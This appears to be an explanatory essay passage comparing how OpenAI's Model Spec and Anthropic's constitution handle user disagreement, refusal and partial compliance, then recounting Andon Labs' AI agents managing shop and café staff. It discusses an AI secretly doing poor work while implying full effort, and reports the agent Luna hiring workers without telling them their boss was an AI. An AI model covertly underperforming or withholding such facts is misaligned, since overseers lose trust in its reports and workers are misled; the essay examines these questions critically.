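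Under the Spec, the model should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if a task looks like a test or a simulation. According to 日本時事新聞, this is because people can measure a model's safety properly only if it behaves the same way in training, testing and use. Evolution strategies lacked this consistency in the oversight game.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should handle everyday disagreements by informing people without deciding for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who may later regret an angry email. The model can raise the point, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will want "as a decision the user has already made". 日本時事新聞 recounts another example, in which a user who once asked the model not to let him order sweets on impulse now asks for a chocolate cake. Ordering it without comment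 would ignore the earlier request, and flatly refusing would give that request too much weight, so the model should ask whether this is an intended exception or whether he would like to wait before deciding.

That is close to the middle ground Milli and colleagues recommend, because the model uses the earlier request to question the new one but leaves the decision to the user. OpenAI defended this division of roles in March 2026, arguing that if it trained models to obey only instructions the models considered good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

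The cake is an easy case, and Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers that don't help with hard cases. The Model Spec also describes intended behaviour. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives its highest priority to Claude not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it. Claude may still decline a task. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, it should then act as a "transparent conscientious objector". It doesn't have to give its reasons, but it must make clear that it isn't helping. If it helps with only part of a task, it should say so, and it should never deliberately do worse work while implying that it is doing its best.

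Here the AI is in the operator's position, because it receives instructions and may follow only some of them. The constitution in effect permits it to override an instruction but not to work around one. A model that secretly does poor work leaves a record that looks like full compliance, as a nurse does when she scans a barcode taped to the cart. A refusal is more useful when the model gives a reason, because otherwise the person can't tell whether to correct the instruction or the model.

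### AI agents that manage people

In a few businesses, AI agents now give the instructions and people carry them out. In April 2026, the startup Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by Luna, an agent that uses Claude models. Luna hired two full-time workers but, SFist (2026) reports, didn't tell them in their interviews that their only boss would be an AI. Luna also failed to schedule anyone for the opening day, and one of the workers came in at short notice. The worker made up for the agent's mistake, as nurses do when they fetch a missing drug, but did so at the agent's request.

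In August, Luna was involved in its first dismissal, of an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna repeatedly warned the employee and then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). TNW's *The AI store manager fired its first human* adds that someone first had to remind Luna of its own rules, and that all of its important decisions so far had followed a prompt from a person. The dismissal is therefore weak evidence of how an AI manager would treat partial compliance without human prompting or review.

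The workers also have protections that staff elsewhere might lack. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs employs them directly and guarantees their pay, and quotes the company's statement that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", followed by "For now." An employee with guaranteed pay can reject a bad instruction with less risk than a courier whose account depends on an algorithm.

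Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona orders the supplies. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the café's first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling.

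Unlike a packer who quietly takes a larger box, the baristas could tell the system why its instruction wouldn't work, and they did so before anyone tried it. They also keep their own record of Mona's mistakes by displaying its strangest purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. These anecdotes come from one company and don't show how often staff followed, changed or ignored instructions, or whether a human manager would have done better.
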